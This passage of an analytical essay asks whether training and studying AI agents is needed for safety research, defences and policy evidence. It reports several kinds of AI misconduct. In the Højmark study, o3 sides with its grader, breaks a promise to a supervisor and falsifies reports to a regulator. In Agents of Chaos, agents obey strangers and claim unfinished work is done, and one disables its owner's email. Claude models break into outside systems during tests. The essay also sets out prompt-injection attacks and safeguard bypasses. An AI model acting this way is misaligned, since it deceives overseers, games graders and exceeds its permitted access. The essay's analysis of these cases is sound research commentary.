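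This research needs reinforcement learning, because the model has to discover that cheating is rewarded. It does not clearly need agentic training. A developer might use programming problems with automatic checks to improve reasoning, and a model can cheat on them without working for hours or using many tools. In realism, the experiments fall between special circumstances and ordinary training. The researchers left loopholes open and supplied information about them, but as Golechha and colleagues point out, documents about reward hacking could easily enter a real model's pretraining data, and may have done so already.

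The replication is mixed evidence for premise 3. Small open models were enough to reproduce the cheating and reveal a new problem with written reasoning, but not to show how far misconduct would spread in a frontier model. Golechha and colleagues could not tell whether model size, the ease of memorising the cheats or some other difference from Anthropic's training explained their weaker results.

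### Following o3 through its training

Even a model that never cheats may be behaving well for the wrong reason. In one experiment, researchers rewarded a game-playing agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run right, and nobody could see the mistake until the coin was moved. A language model might similarly learn to do whatever is rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its work. Such a model looks perfectly obedient as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants.

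Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to separate the two in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. The team came from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards, and they measure it by changing those beliefs.

The researchers began with coding style choices with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks. For each choice, they generated thousands of fictional memos, articles and training manuals. In one set, the grader preferred double quotation marks and users preferred single ones. Another set reversed these preferences. They trained one copy of a model on each set and gave both copies the same programming tasks. The documents described only what people and graders preferred, not how AI systems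 behaved, so the model had no behaviour to imitate.

The grader's preferences had to conflict with someone else's. Otherwise, a model that learned that the grader liked double quotation marks might infer that users liked them too, and use them to please the users. The researchers trained the beliefs into the model instead of stating them in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve the prompt or treat it as a test.

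Percentages near 0 or 100 have little room to move, so Højmark and colleagues compare log-odds:

Δ = log(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − log(p₂ / (1 − p₂))

Here p₁ is how often one copy uses double quotation marks when its documents describe the grader as preferring them and users as not preferring them. p₂ is how often the other copy uses them when its documents describe the reverse. If Δ is positive, the model follows the grader's preference over the users'.

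The researchers applied this to four versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They made 36 altered copies of each version, covering three coding styles and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones. The results changed comparatively little when the conflict did not involve the grader, so the training had not simply made o3 more responsive to authority in general.

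They then tested honesty with a task in which o3 had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish the job. When the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing and an OpenAI leadership that wanted honesty, the latest version broke its promise 87% of the time. When the two preferences were swapped, the rate was 9%. For an early version, the rates were 40% and 24%. The gap between the two conditions, measured in log-odds, grew from about 0.7 in the early version to 4.2 in the latest.

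The late version broke its promise about 87% of the time before it had seen any documents, so that figure is not the effect of teaching a model that lying pays. Its behaviour changed when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty, while learning that OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty made almost no difference. A second task, in which the model could falsify reports to a regulator, showed the same pattern.

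To check the method, Højmark and colleagues used model organisms. They trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, each to please a different party: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The measurement mostly identified the correct party, but it failed for the copy trained to please users, which appeared to favour the grader slightly on three of four sets of tasks. They also tested two models that the nonprofit Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests. The gap in favour of the grader was 86 percentage points in the model that cheated more thoroughly, compared with 33 in the original model. In the other model, based on Kimi K2.5, the gap was 15 points, up from 2 before the training.

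The study covers only one training run and mostly short tasks. In a December 2026 LessWrong post, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji reported trying the method on Olmo 3 before and after reinforcement learning and not finding the effect. Olmo's training may have been too different from o3's to produce the rise, or the rise may be specific to o3. A failed replication is also hard to interpret because Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training many times before the method worked reliably.

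The researchers in this study were measuring how months of training with rewards had changed o3, so a scaffold could not have replaced it. They needed several versions of the model from a real training run, which outsiders can get only if a developer shares them. It is less clear whether the run had to include long tasks, because the increase was pronounced on single-answer Python problems but smaller and less consistent on realistic agentic coding.

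| Study | Place on the scale | What it needed |
|---|---|---|
| *Sleeper Agents* (2024) | Existence proof | Neither a scaffold nor agentic training |
| *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) | Special circumstances | A scaffold |
| Anthropic's reward hacking study (November 2025) | Between special circumstances and ordinary training | Reinforcement learning on coding tasks, not necessarily long ones |
| Højmark and colleagues (2026) | Ordinary training, but without its safety stage | Saved versions of a frontier model from a reinforcement learning run |

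### Which traits spread

A single training run can show that a trait became more common, but not why. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make traits more or less common during reinforcement learning. It is meant to identify the pressures that favour misaligned traits, so that developers can address the cause. More varied training is one candidate. *Physics of RL*, an essay built around a toy model, hypothesises that it makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

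As a simplified example, suppose training includes 10,000 successful attempts. If they all take place in one environment, a habit that works only in that environment can be reinforced 10,000 times. If they are spread evenly over 100 environments that each need a different habit, each habit can be reinforced only 100 times. Working out what the grader rewards succeeds in every environment, so that strategy can still be reinforced all 10,000 times.

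In the essay's toy model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate by the end if the training is varied enough. The boundary between the cases where it dominates and those where it doesn't is roughly a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales. Each tenfold drop in reward-seeking's starting frequency therefore multiplies the variety needed for it to dominate by a roughly constant factor.

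Variety also favours useful general skills, such as arithmetic and careful checking. It could even favour a habit of doing what the user meant, if graders reliably reward it. The danger comes from environments where cheating or flattery scores better than honest work, because a model that tracks what the grader rewards has the advantage there.

To test such a prediction, researchers have to train several copies of a model with the same amount of computation but different amounts of variety, and measure how common the trait is at each stage. They can't do this with a finished model. Small models are enough for much of this work, and Apollo Research checked its framework on a range of models and training methods. But how common reward-seeking is at the start of training probably depends on how much a model already knows about AI training, which tends to increase with capability. To learn whether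 the prediction holds at the frontier, researchers need frontier training runs or model versions saved during them.

This helps the preparedness case less than it might seem to. Much of the variety could come from reasoning problems, so a developer that withheld agentic training could still run the experiment. And if the prediction is right, teaching a frontier model to do hundreds of kinds of jobs would efficiently train it to seek reward, which is a reason to hesitate.

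### What a planted failure can prove

The most common objection to model organisms is that a deliberately built failure is weak evidence of what will arise unprompted. Critics raised it as soon as the 2023 proposal appeared. One commented below the post that such experiments mainly show which dangerous things a model can do and how much bad behaviour the training data allows, and give very little sign of whether the model is inclined to do those things.

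A defender replied that researchers can measure an inclination by how much training it takes to overcome it. Suppose they train a capable model on very easy maths problems with correct answers. A model that always answers as well as it can would fit this training, but so would one that answers like a twelve-year-old and would make a child's mistakes on harder problems. The researchers can then use harder problems to find out which one the training produced. If the childish version never appears, they can add examples that favour it until it does. The more examples it takes, the more strongly ordinary training favours the model that does its best. The critic still thought that this too would mostly measure ability and how loosely the training data constrained the model's behaviour.

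Graded realism partly answers the objection. The objection applies fully to *Sleeper Agents*, where the researchers chose the behaviour and trained it into the model. It applies much less to o3, since nobody at OpenAI set out to make the model side with its grader. Højmark and colleagues did plant beliefs, but they used them to measure a tendency that was already there. Two versions of o3 also wrote about what a grader would want in 30% to 32% of transcripts from tests designed to elicit such reasoning.

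Other parts of the objection remain. Hubinger and colleagues concede that planted and natural failures may work differently inside the model, so a remedy for one might not help with the other. They suggest producing the same failure in several ways, for instance by instructing one model to misbehave and training another to do so without the instruction, and trusting only the findings that hold for all of them. Golechha and colleagues add that biologists can compare a mouse with a person, whereas alignment researchers cannot yet examine the future models they are worried about. The best they can do is build model organisms by a process that could plausibly produce those future models.

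A remedy that fails on a planted flaw cannot be relied on, but success is weaker evidence that a remedy works, because the flaw may simply have been shallow. Højmark and colleagues suspect this of their own model organisms, which they made with relatively little training. Taylor and colleagues had a similar worry about password-locked models.

For the same reason, it is hard to accept the claim by Hubinger and colleagues that their programme makes people safer whether it succeeds or fails. They reason that if researchers struggle to produce a failure, alignment must be easier than people feared. But researchers might also struggle because their experiment was badly designed or, as they admit in the proposal, because a sufficiently deceptive model was hiding the failure.

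Deliberately flawed models provide the most convincing evidence when researchers use them to check a measurement. Redwood Research's cheating models showed that the measurement rises when reward-seeking is likely to be present, though they did not show that o3 was a reward-seeker. Without such models, a surprising result from a real model would be much harder to trust.

Real incidents show what this work can miss. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet, and they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment this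 severe. These failures are at the most realistic end of the scale, and only agents capable of carrying out a long attack could have produced them.

But Anthropic could not find a single root cause of the failure. This is a common difficulty with accidents, because nobody controls the conditions in advance. Anthropic has since added a repeatable version to its tests, a misconfigured hacking exercise that a model cannot solve within the rules. Researchers can vary this exercise as they would a model organism. The failure was discovered in agents already in use, and nobody had thought to plant it, but a deliberate experiment is now the best way to study it.

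### If developers never did the training

Experimenting on the failures that agentic training creates is a poor reason to train agents if those failures matter only to developers who do that training. How far that condition holds depends on the kinds of training that developers gave up.

Withholding agentic training would probably prevent most failures like Anthropic's four incidents, at least inside the developer's own systems, because a model without practice at long tasks would be less likely to complete an attack. It would not prevent reward hacking. ICLR Blogposts recounts that early in the training of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, imperfect scoring rules led it to skip its reasoning, guess repeatedly or write placeholder phrases where the reasoning belonged. Rewards for correct answers were enough to cause this behavior, and developers who withhold agentic training would presumably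 keep using such rewards to improve their models' scientific skill. They would still need to study models that cheat, and could do much of that research without agents.

Developers could go further and stop rewarding outcomes altogether, as in Bengio's Predictor, which is trained only to fit its data, and the process-oriented learning that Anthropic described in 2023. For these developers, experiments like the one on o3 would mainly be evidence that they had made the right choice. They would have less reason to repeat the experiments on each new generation, unless they expected someone else to train the agents.

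It is unclear how much agentic training adds to the reward-seeking that reasoning training already produces. A developer could find out by training two copies of one pretrained model, one on short reasoning problems and the other on long tasks with tools, and applying the method of Højmark and colleagues to both. If the copies turned out alike, withholding agentic training would do little to prevent reward-seeking. If the copy trained on long tasks sided with its grader much more often, the case for withholding would be stronger, though the developer would have had to build an agent to learn this. Højmark and colleagues' summary for OpenAI's research blog, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, recommends checking for reward-seeking throughout training, when a developer can still change course.

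## Defences that were built by studying or using agents

Some defences protect people from agents, for example by stopping an AI travel agent from emailing a family's card number to a stranger. Others use agents to protect something else, for example by having them search a web browser for security flaws. Engineers can design much of the protection against agents before any capable agent exists, but defences that use agents depend more directly on how capable the agents are.

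### Hidden instructions

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material that an agent will read. Suppose a parent asks an agent to send train tickets to Aunt Ruth at the new address in her latest email. An attacker has forged that email and added, in white text on a white background, an instruction to send the family's card details too. The model receives the request and the email as one stream of text, and it may follow instructions in both.

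Debenedetti and colleagues describe a defence called CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It is a scaffold that separates planning from reading:

1. One model sees only the parent's request. It writes a short program that finds Ruth's latest email, extracts the address and sends the tickets there.
2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns only an address.
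3. An interpreter runs the program and labels each piece of data with its source and the people who may see it.
4. Before any action with consequences, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy. It might ask the parent to approve an address that came from an unverified email.

The instruction about card details fails because the first model wrote the program without seeing the email, and the program has no step that sends card details. The attacker can still trick the second model into returning the wrong address, so the fourth step is necessary.

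Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of 97 tasks in areas such as email, banking and travel. It completed 77% of them with a guarantee that no injected text could make it break its policies, compared with 84% for an undefended system. The guarantee covers only actions, so a poisoned email can still produce a false summary. Someone also has to write the policies, and a user who gets too many requests for approval will start approving them unread.

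Little of this design came from watching agents. The programmer Simon Willison proposed splitting the work between two models in 2023, and the labels and policies adapt much older methods of controlling how programs share data. But to find out how much the defence would reduce an agent's usefulness, Debenedetti and colleagues needed models that could use tools.

Defences that train or instruct a model to ignore hidden instructions need far more testing. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and similar tricks, adapting their attacks to each one. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the designers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. A reviewer would have struggled to predict those rates from the designs alone, so premise 2 is stronger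 for defences that rely on a model's learned behaviour than for those that rely on the program around the model.

### Identifiers and activity records

Other proposals would help people find out which agent did something and who is responsible for it. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) discusses agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. With an identifier, a railway company could see that an agent was using its website, and possibly also who had built the agent and on whose behalf it was acting. If the agent bought 400 tickets instead of four, the company would know whom to contact, and the log would help an investigator find the step that went wrong.

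These measures have drawbacks. Logs of everything an agent does contain private information, and a company that holds them for millions of people gains power over those people. An agent that someone runs on their own computer may have no identifier and keep no log.

Chan and colleagues published their proposals in January 2024, when agents failed at most long tasks, so the basic ideas did not depend on capable agents. Efforts to turn them into standards came later. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced an initiative whose priorities include agent identity, authorisation and security. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), which tested live agents that had none of these protections, cites the initiative as context.

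### Two weeks with live agents

Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks in February 2026 trying to break six agents. The agents ran in OpenClaw, the scaffold that Kapoor and colleagues used to publish an app. Four used the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual machine, memory that carried over between sessions, an email account and access to a chat server. The agents could run any command and rewrite their own operating instructions.

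Shapira and colleagues describe eleven cases of failure. Agents obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information, used up computing resources in loops and passed unsafe practices to one another. In several cases, an agent reported finishing a task when the state of the computer showed it had not.

In one case, a researcher who was not Ash's owner gave the agent a fictional password to keep secret, then pressed it to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting email. After asking the same researcher twice for confirmation, it reset its email program and lost access to its mail. It had not properly checked whether the secret was gone.

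A design review could have found most of the security holes. Anyone reading the configuration would have seen that strangers could give orders to a program with almost unlimited control of a computer, and that a chat display name does not prove who is typing. In a later version of the study, Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up did not follow OpenClaw's security recommendations, which warn against giving untrusted people direct access to an agent. One agent also kept answering messages it had already answered because nobody had told it when to stop. Such reply loops are an old problem with automatic email.

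The same review would probably have missed much of the behaviour. A reviewer could have flagged the missing delete tool, but would hardly have predicted that an agent would disable its owner's email to protect a stranger's secret. The reviewer might also have overestimated how independent the agents would be. OpenClaw prompts an agent every half hour to look for work, yet these agents rarely pursued a goal when prompted and kept asking their owners for detailed instructions. The agents also resisted some attacks, for example by refusing to help forge an email, and a reviewer could not have known in advance which attacks would fail.

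These observations can improve the proposals for identifiers and records. An identifier for the agent would not have protected Ash's owner, because Ash needed a way to verify the person giving the order. Since agents sometimes report work they have not done, investigators need logs made by the computer rather than the agent's own account. Shapira and colleagues wanted to establish that such failures occur and did not try to measure how often, so the study cannot show which defence matters most.

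Companies that sell agents have similar trouble protecting them. For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 developers of agent products at IBM. Eight raised the risk that an agent would violate the written policies meant to govern it, and one said of such rules that "the constraints are not really constraints". Security staff had flagged another developer's agent for trying to find and delete the root folder, which contains all of a computer's files. The developers relied on human approval, access controls and limits on what their agents could do, which made the products less autonomous. They lacked reliable ways to tell whether these controls worked. Experience with real agents had shown them many problems but had not yet produced mature solutions.

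### The attack on HAWK

Agents can also help defenders by attacking a system before criminals do. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures, which prove that a message or website is authentic. It was designed to resist attacks by future quantum computers. It had passed two rounds of expert review, and nobody had deployed it.

HAWK relied on lattices, which are regular grids of points in a space with hundreds of dimensions. Its designers hid a simple lattice with a secret transformation. An attacker who could work out how the disguised lattice matched the simple one could forge signatures. A 2025 paper by van Gent and Pulles, *HAWK*, showed that knowing a certain kind of hidden symmetry would make this much easier by reducing the problem to a lattice with at most half as many dimensions. But they did not have a symmetry that worked against HAWK.

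Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how several copies of Claude Mythos Preview found such an attack, working together in a closed environment with mathematical software and published research. One copy wrongly rejected the central idea as infeasible, but another found a way to make it work. The one researcher who supervised them knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave advice on project management. Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000.

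The attack recovers the symmetry by finding the shortest vector, or step between points, in a lattice that anyone can compute from the public key. The time this takes grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. For HAWK-512, one of the two versions proposed for real use, the best earlier method of this type needed searches in up to 513 dimensions, while the new one needs 257. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Anthropic's estimate of the number of basic operations needed to recover a key fell from 2^150 to 2^108, a factor of about four trillion.

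That is still far more operations than any attacker could perform. Anthropic demonstrated the whole attack only on HAWK-256, a deliberately weak version the designers had published as a challenge. The attack takes about three hours and 42 minutes there on a 96-core server. But HAWK's main attraction was efficiency, and its designers concluded that the obvious repairs, such as doubling its parameters, would make it uncompetitive. They had known about the attack since June, and they withdrew HAWK on July 29, the day after Anthropic published it.

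Researchers might have reached a similar result soon afterwards without the agents. Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, said that three or four earlier attacks had come very close. A person reached similar results later that week, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). *Dimension Reduction for SVP in Hawk* (Mureau and Pellet-Mary, 2026), submitted on July 30, describes a different attack that would need 385 dimensions for HAWK-512, which is weaker than Anthropic's attack but clearly better than the earlier 513. The agents therefore seem to have saved weeks or months on a system that nobody was using yet.

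They also needed no fundamentally new mathematics. The blog Cryptography Engineering (2026) attributes the result to a more thorough use of known tools, a kind of work it considers AI very good at. This supports using agents, since agentic training should improve a model's ability to persist through a long search. But Anthropic did not test a model with equal mathematical skill and no agentic training, so it is unclear how much of the result depended on autonomy.

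An expert who directs each step might get some of the same benefit. In *On AI & Cryptanalysis*, Saarinen (2026) used two commercial models to check an earlier claim that HAWK could be broken efficiently, and traced the error to one of the claim's assumptions in 48 hours, with perhaps a few hundred prompts. The models ran in coding scaffolds and had probably received agentic training, so this is not a clean comparison either. But Saarinen supplied much of the direction that Anthropic's agents supplied for themselves.

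### Many flaws, fewer repairs

Agents have found flaws in ordinary software on a much larger scale. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave the model Mythos Preview to a group of large technology companies and more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. The model had already found a flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that people had missed for 27 years, and another in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. It may have found such flaws decades sooner than people would have. Anthropic attributes the model's ability to find flaws to its skill at both agentic coding and reasoning.

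The partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Repairs went well where an organisation controlled its own code. In a May update on the project, Anthropic reported that Mozilla had found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing the model, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Claude model. Business customers had also used a publicly available model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

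Open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain, has been harder to repair. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of what its models have found there:

| Stage, as of November 2, 2026 | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to 680 projects | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 629 |

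Only about one in eight of the reported flaws has a known repair. Finding flaws has become easy enough that people now spend most of their effort checking reports and writing patches, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. The company sent 3,225 of the reports directly to maintainers without an independent check.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is much harsher. VulnCheck, which sells security data, found that maintainers of the widely used program curl had rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not being vulnerabilities and confirmed six, all of low severity. It also counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, a third of the number on the company's dashboard. The curl figures are compatible with the outside firms' 94% confirmation rate, which covers only flaws those firms reviewed and counts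 some bugs that maintainers see no need to fix.

There is strong evidence that agents can find flaws, but only modest evidence so far that they have made open-source software safer. Agents can also write patches, but The Hacker News cites research by two security companies showing that AI-written patches can introduce new risks. Repairing flaws may also require less autonomy than finding them, since SWE-Swiss-32B performed nearly as well as a trained agent by following a fixed procedure.

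### The defenders' head start

Attackers can also use agents that find software flaws. Anthropic acknowledges that models like Mythos Preview greatly reduce the time and cost of both finding and exploiting flaws. If attackers get such models before most repairs are finished, building the agents may have made software less safe, at least for a while. Agents have also attacked real systems during tests, without any criminal directing them.

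The usual reply is that developers can give defenders access first. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview rather than withholding it entirely. It kept the model from the public but extended access to about 150 more organisations in June and introduced three levels of access for vetted security teams in October.

Such controls work only as well as the vetting behind them. On a test of 50 hacking tasks, Anthropic's safeguards blocked all 50 for ordinary users of Claude Opus 5.5 and 46 for teams with the basic defensive level of access. They blocked none for teams authorised to stage practice attacks, and the model completed 34 tasks for those teams, as many as it did without safeguards. These teams need the model's full attacking ability to test defences, so a criminal who passed the vetting would have it too.

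A head start helps with a particular flaw only if defenders can find it, confirm it, write a patch and get people to install the patch before attackers have an equally good model. Anthropic reported in May that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but that average leaves out flaws that nobody had patched yet. If all 629 known open-source repairs were made in the seven months after the project began, repairing the other 4,458 reported flaws at the same rate would take about four years. The actual time may be shorter, since many reports are recent and Anthropic misses some patches, but few people expect attackers to need four years to catch up.

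Nobody has measured how long the head start lasts. Mythos Preview was still unreleased in late July, nearly four months after the project began, but that doesn't show how long competitors needed to match it. In April Anthropic said only that it would "not be long" before such abilities spread. For HAWK, Mureau and Pellet-Mary's separate attack came between one and two months after the designers were told.

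Between September 8 and November 2, the number of Anthropic's open-source findings marked as duplicates rose from 2 to 1,670. If other people had independently found many of these flaws, the head start on them was already over. But VulnCheck had identified attacks on only two of the 442 catalogued flaws that it traced to Anthropic. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. It could equally mean that defenders patched the flaws in time, or that attackers had not yet used them.

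### Defences that need no agents

Many of the best protections against agents are ordinary security practice. Anthropic recommends the controls that NIST and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre publish, including secure default settings, two-factor authentication and thorough logs. These controls limit the damage from an attack even when nobody has patched the flaw it uses. They would also have prevented some of the failures in *Agents of Chaos*, where the agents had far more access than their work required.

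Programmers can also remove whole classes of flaws without finding each flaw individually. Most of the catalogued flaws that Anthropic has made public are memory errors, such as writing past the end of the space set aside for some data. Languages such as Rust prevent most of these errors. Rewriting old software in one of these languages takes a lot of work, but agents could speed it up.

In formal verification, engineers state exactly what a program should do, then write a mathematical proof that its code does so, which a computer can check. In *seL4* (2009), Klein and colleagues reported such a proof for the core of an operating system. Proving about 8,700 lines of code correct took roughly 20 person-years of work, which is more than most software companies could afford.

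AI may make such proofs much easier to produce, and Saarinen expects even casual programmers to start using methods that were once too laborious. This work suits a model without agentic training unusually well, because the model can propose a proof and a conventional program can accept or reject it. Nobody has to trust the model or let it act on the outside world. Bengio's Scientist AI, which its designers also propose as a guardrail for agents, might be used in this way. But long proofs take many rounds of trial and correction, and a model trained for long tasks would probably finish more of these proofs.

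A proof also protects a system only against the attacks its stated claim covers, and only if its assumptions hold. Cryptography Engineering warns that experts must still check whether a theorem expresses the right claim. HAWK's designers made their security proofs more rigorous over several years, but the proofs assumed that nobody could efficiently match the disguised lattice to the original, and Mythos Preview attacked that assumption. Designers who rely on proofs therefore still need someone to search for attacks on the assumptions, which agents did faster than people in HAWK's case.

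## Evidence for lawmakers and the public

HAWK's designers could check the attack on their scheme themselves, and they had the authority to withdraw the scheme. Lawmakers usually have to rely on other people's evidence about AI agents, and supporters of the preparedness case argue that good evidence has to come from real agents. Governments responded to agents several times in 2026, so we can ask what evidence led them to act and whether producing it required an agent.

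### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which governments commissioned after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, described an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. Rules based on limited evidence may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but if lawmakers wait for stronger evidence, a sudden leap in capability could leave society unprepared. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) quotes the central passage on this dilemma, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) adds that ineffective early rules can become entrenched.

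Suppose there is a one in ten chance that some kind of agent will do 100 billion pounds of damage, and that a rule costing 5 billion would prevent all of it if lawmakers passed it now. Passing it now would prevent 10 billion in damage on average, for a net gain of 5 billion. If lawmakers wait until they know whether the danger is real, they will probably avoid paying for a needless rule, but if the danger is real, they may be too late to prevent all the damage. If they could still prevent 80 billion of it, waiting would be worth 7.5 billion on average (a tenth of the 75 billion left after paying for the rule), and would be the better choice. If they could prevent only 50 billion, waiting would be worth 4.5 billion, and passing the rule now would be better.

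Studying real agents could provide evidence earlier, while people can still prevent most of the damage. The 2025 report warns that waiting until the risk of losing control over AI is clear might not leave enough time to act, at least if progress is extremely rapid and deceptive models are common.

Some rules largely avoid the dilemma. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that demanding proof of harm before passing any rule is self-defeating, because some rules exist to produce that proof. If developers have to document their risks and report incidents, lawmakers learn something even if the danger turns out to be small. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill and insisted on an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". A year later, without waiting for an agent to cause a disaster, he signed a narrower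 law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

Lawmakers can therefore pass evidence-gathering rules without much evidence from agents. They need this evidence more for rules that forbid or limit something, because mistakes in those rules do more harm. They get it mainly from test results, staged demonstrations, records of use, and incidents.

### Test results

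Test results have changed what companies do. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The link between evidence and response is unusually direct in this case because the companies acted on their own tests. But testers can learn much of what they need to know about this danger by asking a model questions, so the example is weak evidence for the claim that good policy needs agents.

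Hacking is a better example for supporters of the preparedness case. After Mythos Preview proved very good at finding software flaws, Anthropic gave defenders access before the public, and OpenAI ran a similar programme. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary government version. Developers can give federal agencies up to 30 days to test a powerful model before other trusted partners receive it, and the agencies will use classified tests to decide which models qualify. *Under the Radar*, from the pro-administration America First Policy Institute, describes the order as a response to the companies' early-access programmes. Evidence from agents thus seems to have influenced government policy by first changing what companies did.

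### Staged demonstrations

Ten days later, a demonstration that users could bypass the safeguards on Anthropic's most powerful public models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, had a faster and much blunter effect. The US Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred Anthropic from giving any foreign person access to the models, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic then cut off every user. The department let some trusted partners back in after two weeks and lifted the controls on Fable four days after that.

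Officials reportedly acted because of the demonstration, making it one of the year's clearest cases of evidence leading to a policy. It also shows the risk of acting early. The demonstration showed that people could remove the safeguards, but not that anyone had done so to cause harm, and the response shut out security teams that were using the models for defence. The officials' concern also did not depend specifically on autonomy. People had been bypassing chatbots' safeguards for years, and officials worried this time because these models were so good at hacking.

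### Records of use

People who use agents every day may notice changes before tests detect them. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, the letter makes three claims: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would pose serious risks, and that building the option to slow down is a good way to address them.

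OpenAI disclosed its agents' break-in at Hugging Face in the same month, but the letter's argument was about research automation. The timing alone doesn't show that the letter was a response to the incident.

The signatories had seen agents at work inside their companies, but IFP noted that they gave no specific justification for their claims. The public evidence was mixed, as Anthropic's measurements suggested that progress had sped up with its Mythos models, while Epoch AI's independent measurements showed no recent speed-up as of August. IFP concluded that the claim about automation had empirical support and that the other two relied more on qualitative arguments. It then used the letter as the starting point for 23 policy recommendations, so the letter has at least helped to shape the debate.

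Better records could settle some of this, but they are hard to collect well. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied partly on a survey of how staff used its models. METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Earlier METR research also showed that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

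### Incidents

Incidents drew the widest response. Within days of OpenAI's disclosure, six US House members from both parties proposed requiring developers to submit their most powerful models to independent security audits, according to a news report posted by Rep. Lieu's office. Another proposal, the Kill Switch Act, would let federal authorities halt AI models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* reports that a House subcommittee also asked OpenAI for a briefing and a group of state attorneys general told the company to preserve its records.

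The disclosure came before all of this but did not necessarily cause all of it. The attorneys general were almost certainly responding to it, because they wanted records of the incident. But a bill that appears within days may have been in draft for months. Senator Maria Cantwell had already sponsored a bill in 2024 to support federal testing of AI models, and she cited the break-in as a further argument for such testing in remarks published by the Senate Commerce Committee.

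The law came first in the European Union, which adopted its AI Act in 2024. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on August 2, 2026. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Commission's AI Office sent its first requests for information to providers of the most advanced models around the world, asking about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor use. The office would probably have asked about those subjects anyway.

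But the office also asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' break-ins and whether these had affected European organisations, questions clearly prompted by the incidents. Both companies had volunteered documents that the office considered insufficient. Formal investigations could begin in December or January and lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). As of early December, the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies.

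The Act exempts research, and the break-ins happened during testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) therefore raises the question of whether the law covers a model that escapes from a test. This gap was known before the incidents made it hard to ignore. METR had argued in January 2025 that AI models can be dangerous before public deployment. According to Fortune (2026), people often dismissed warnings about this kind of incident as hypothetical or alarmist. Experts had foreseen the problem through reasoning, and real agents were needed mainly to convince everyone else.

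The year's international proposals have a weaker link to incidents. After a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue on AI with China and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The summer's break-ins may well have made such a channel seem more useful. But the two governments were discussing the dangers of AI before the break-ins, and in November 2024 their presidents had agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

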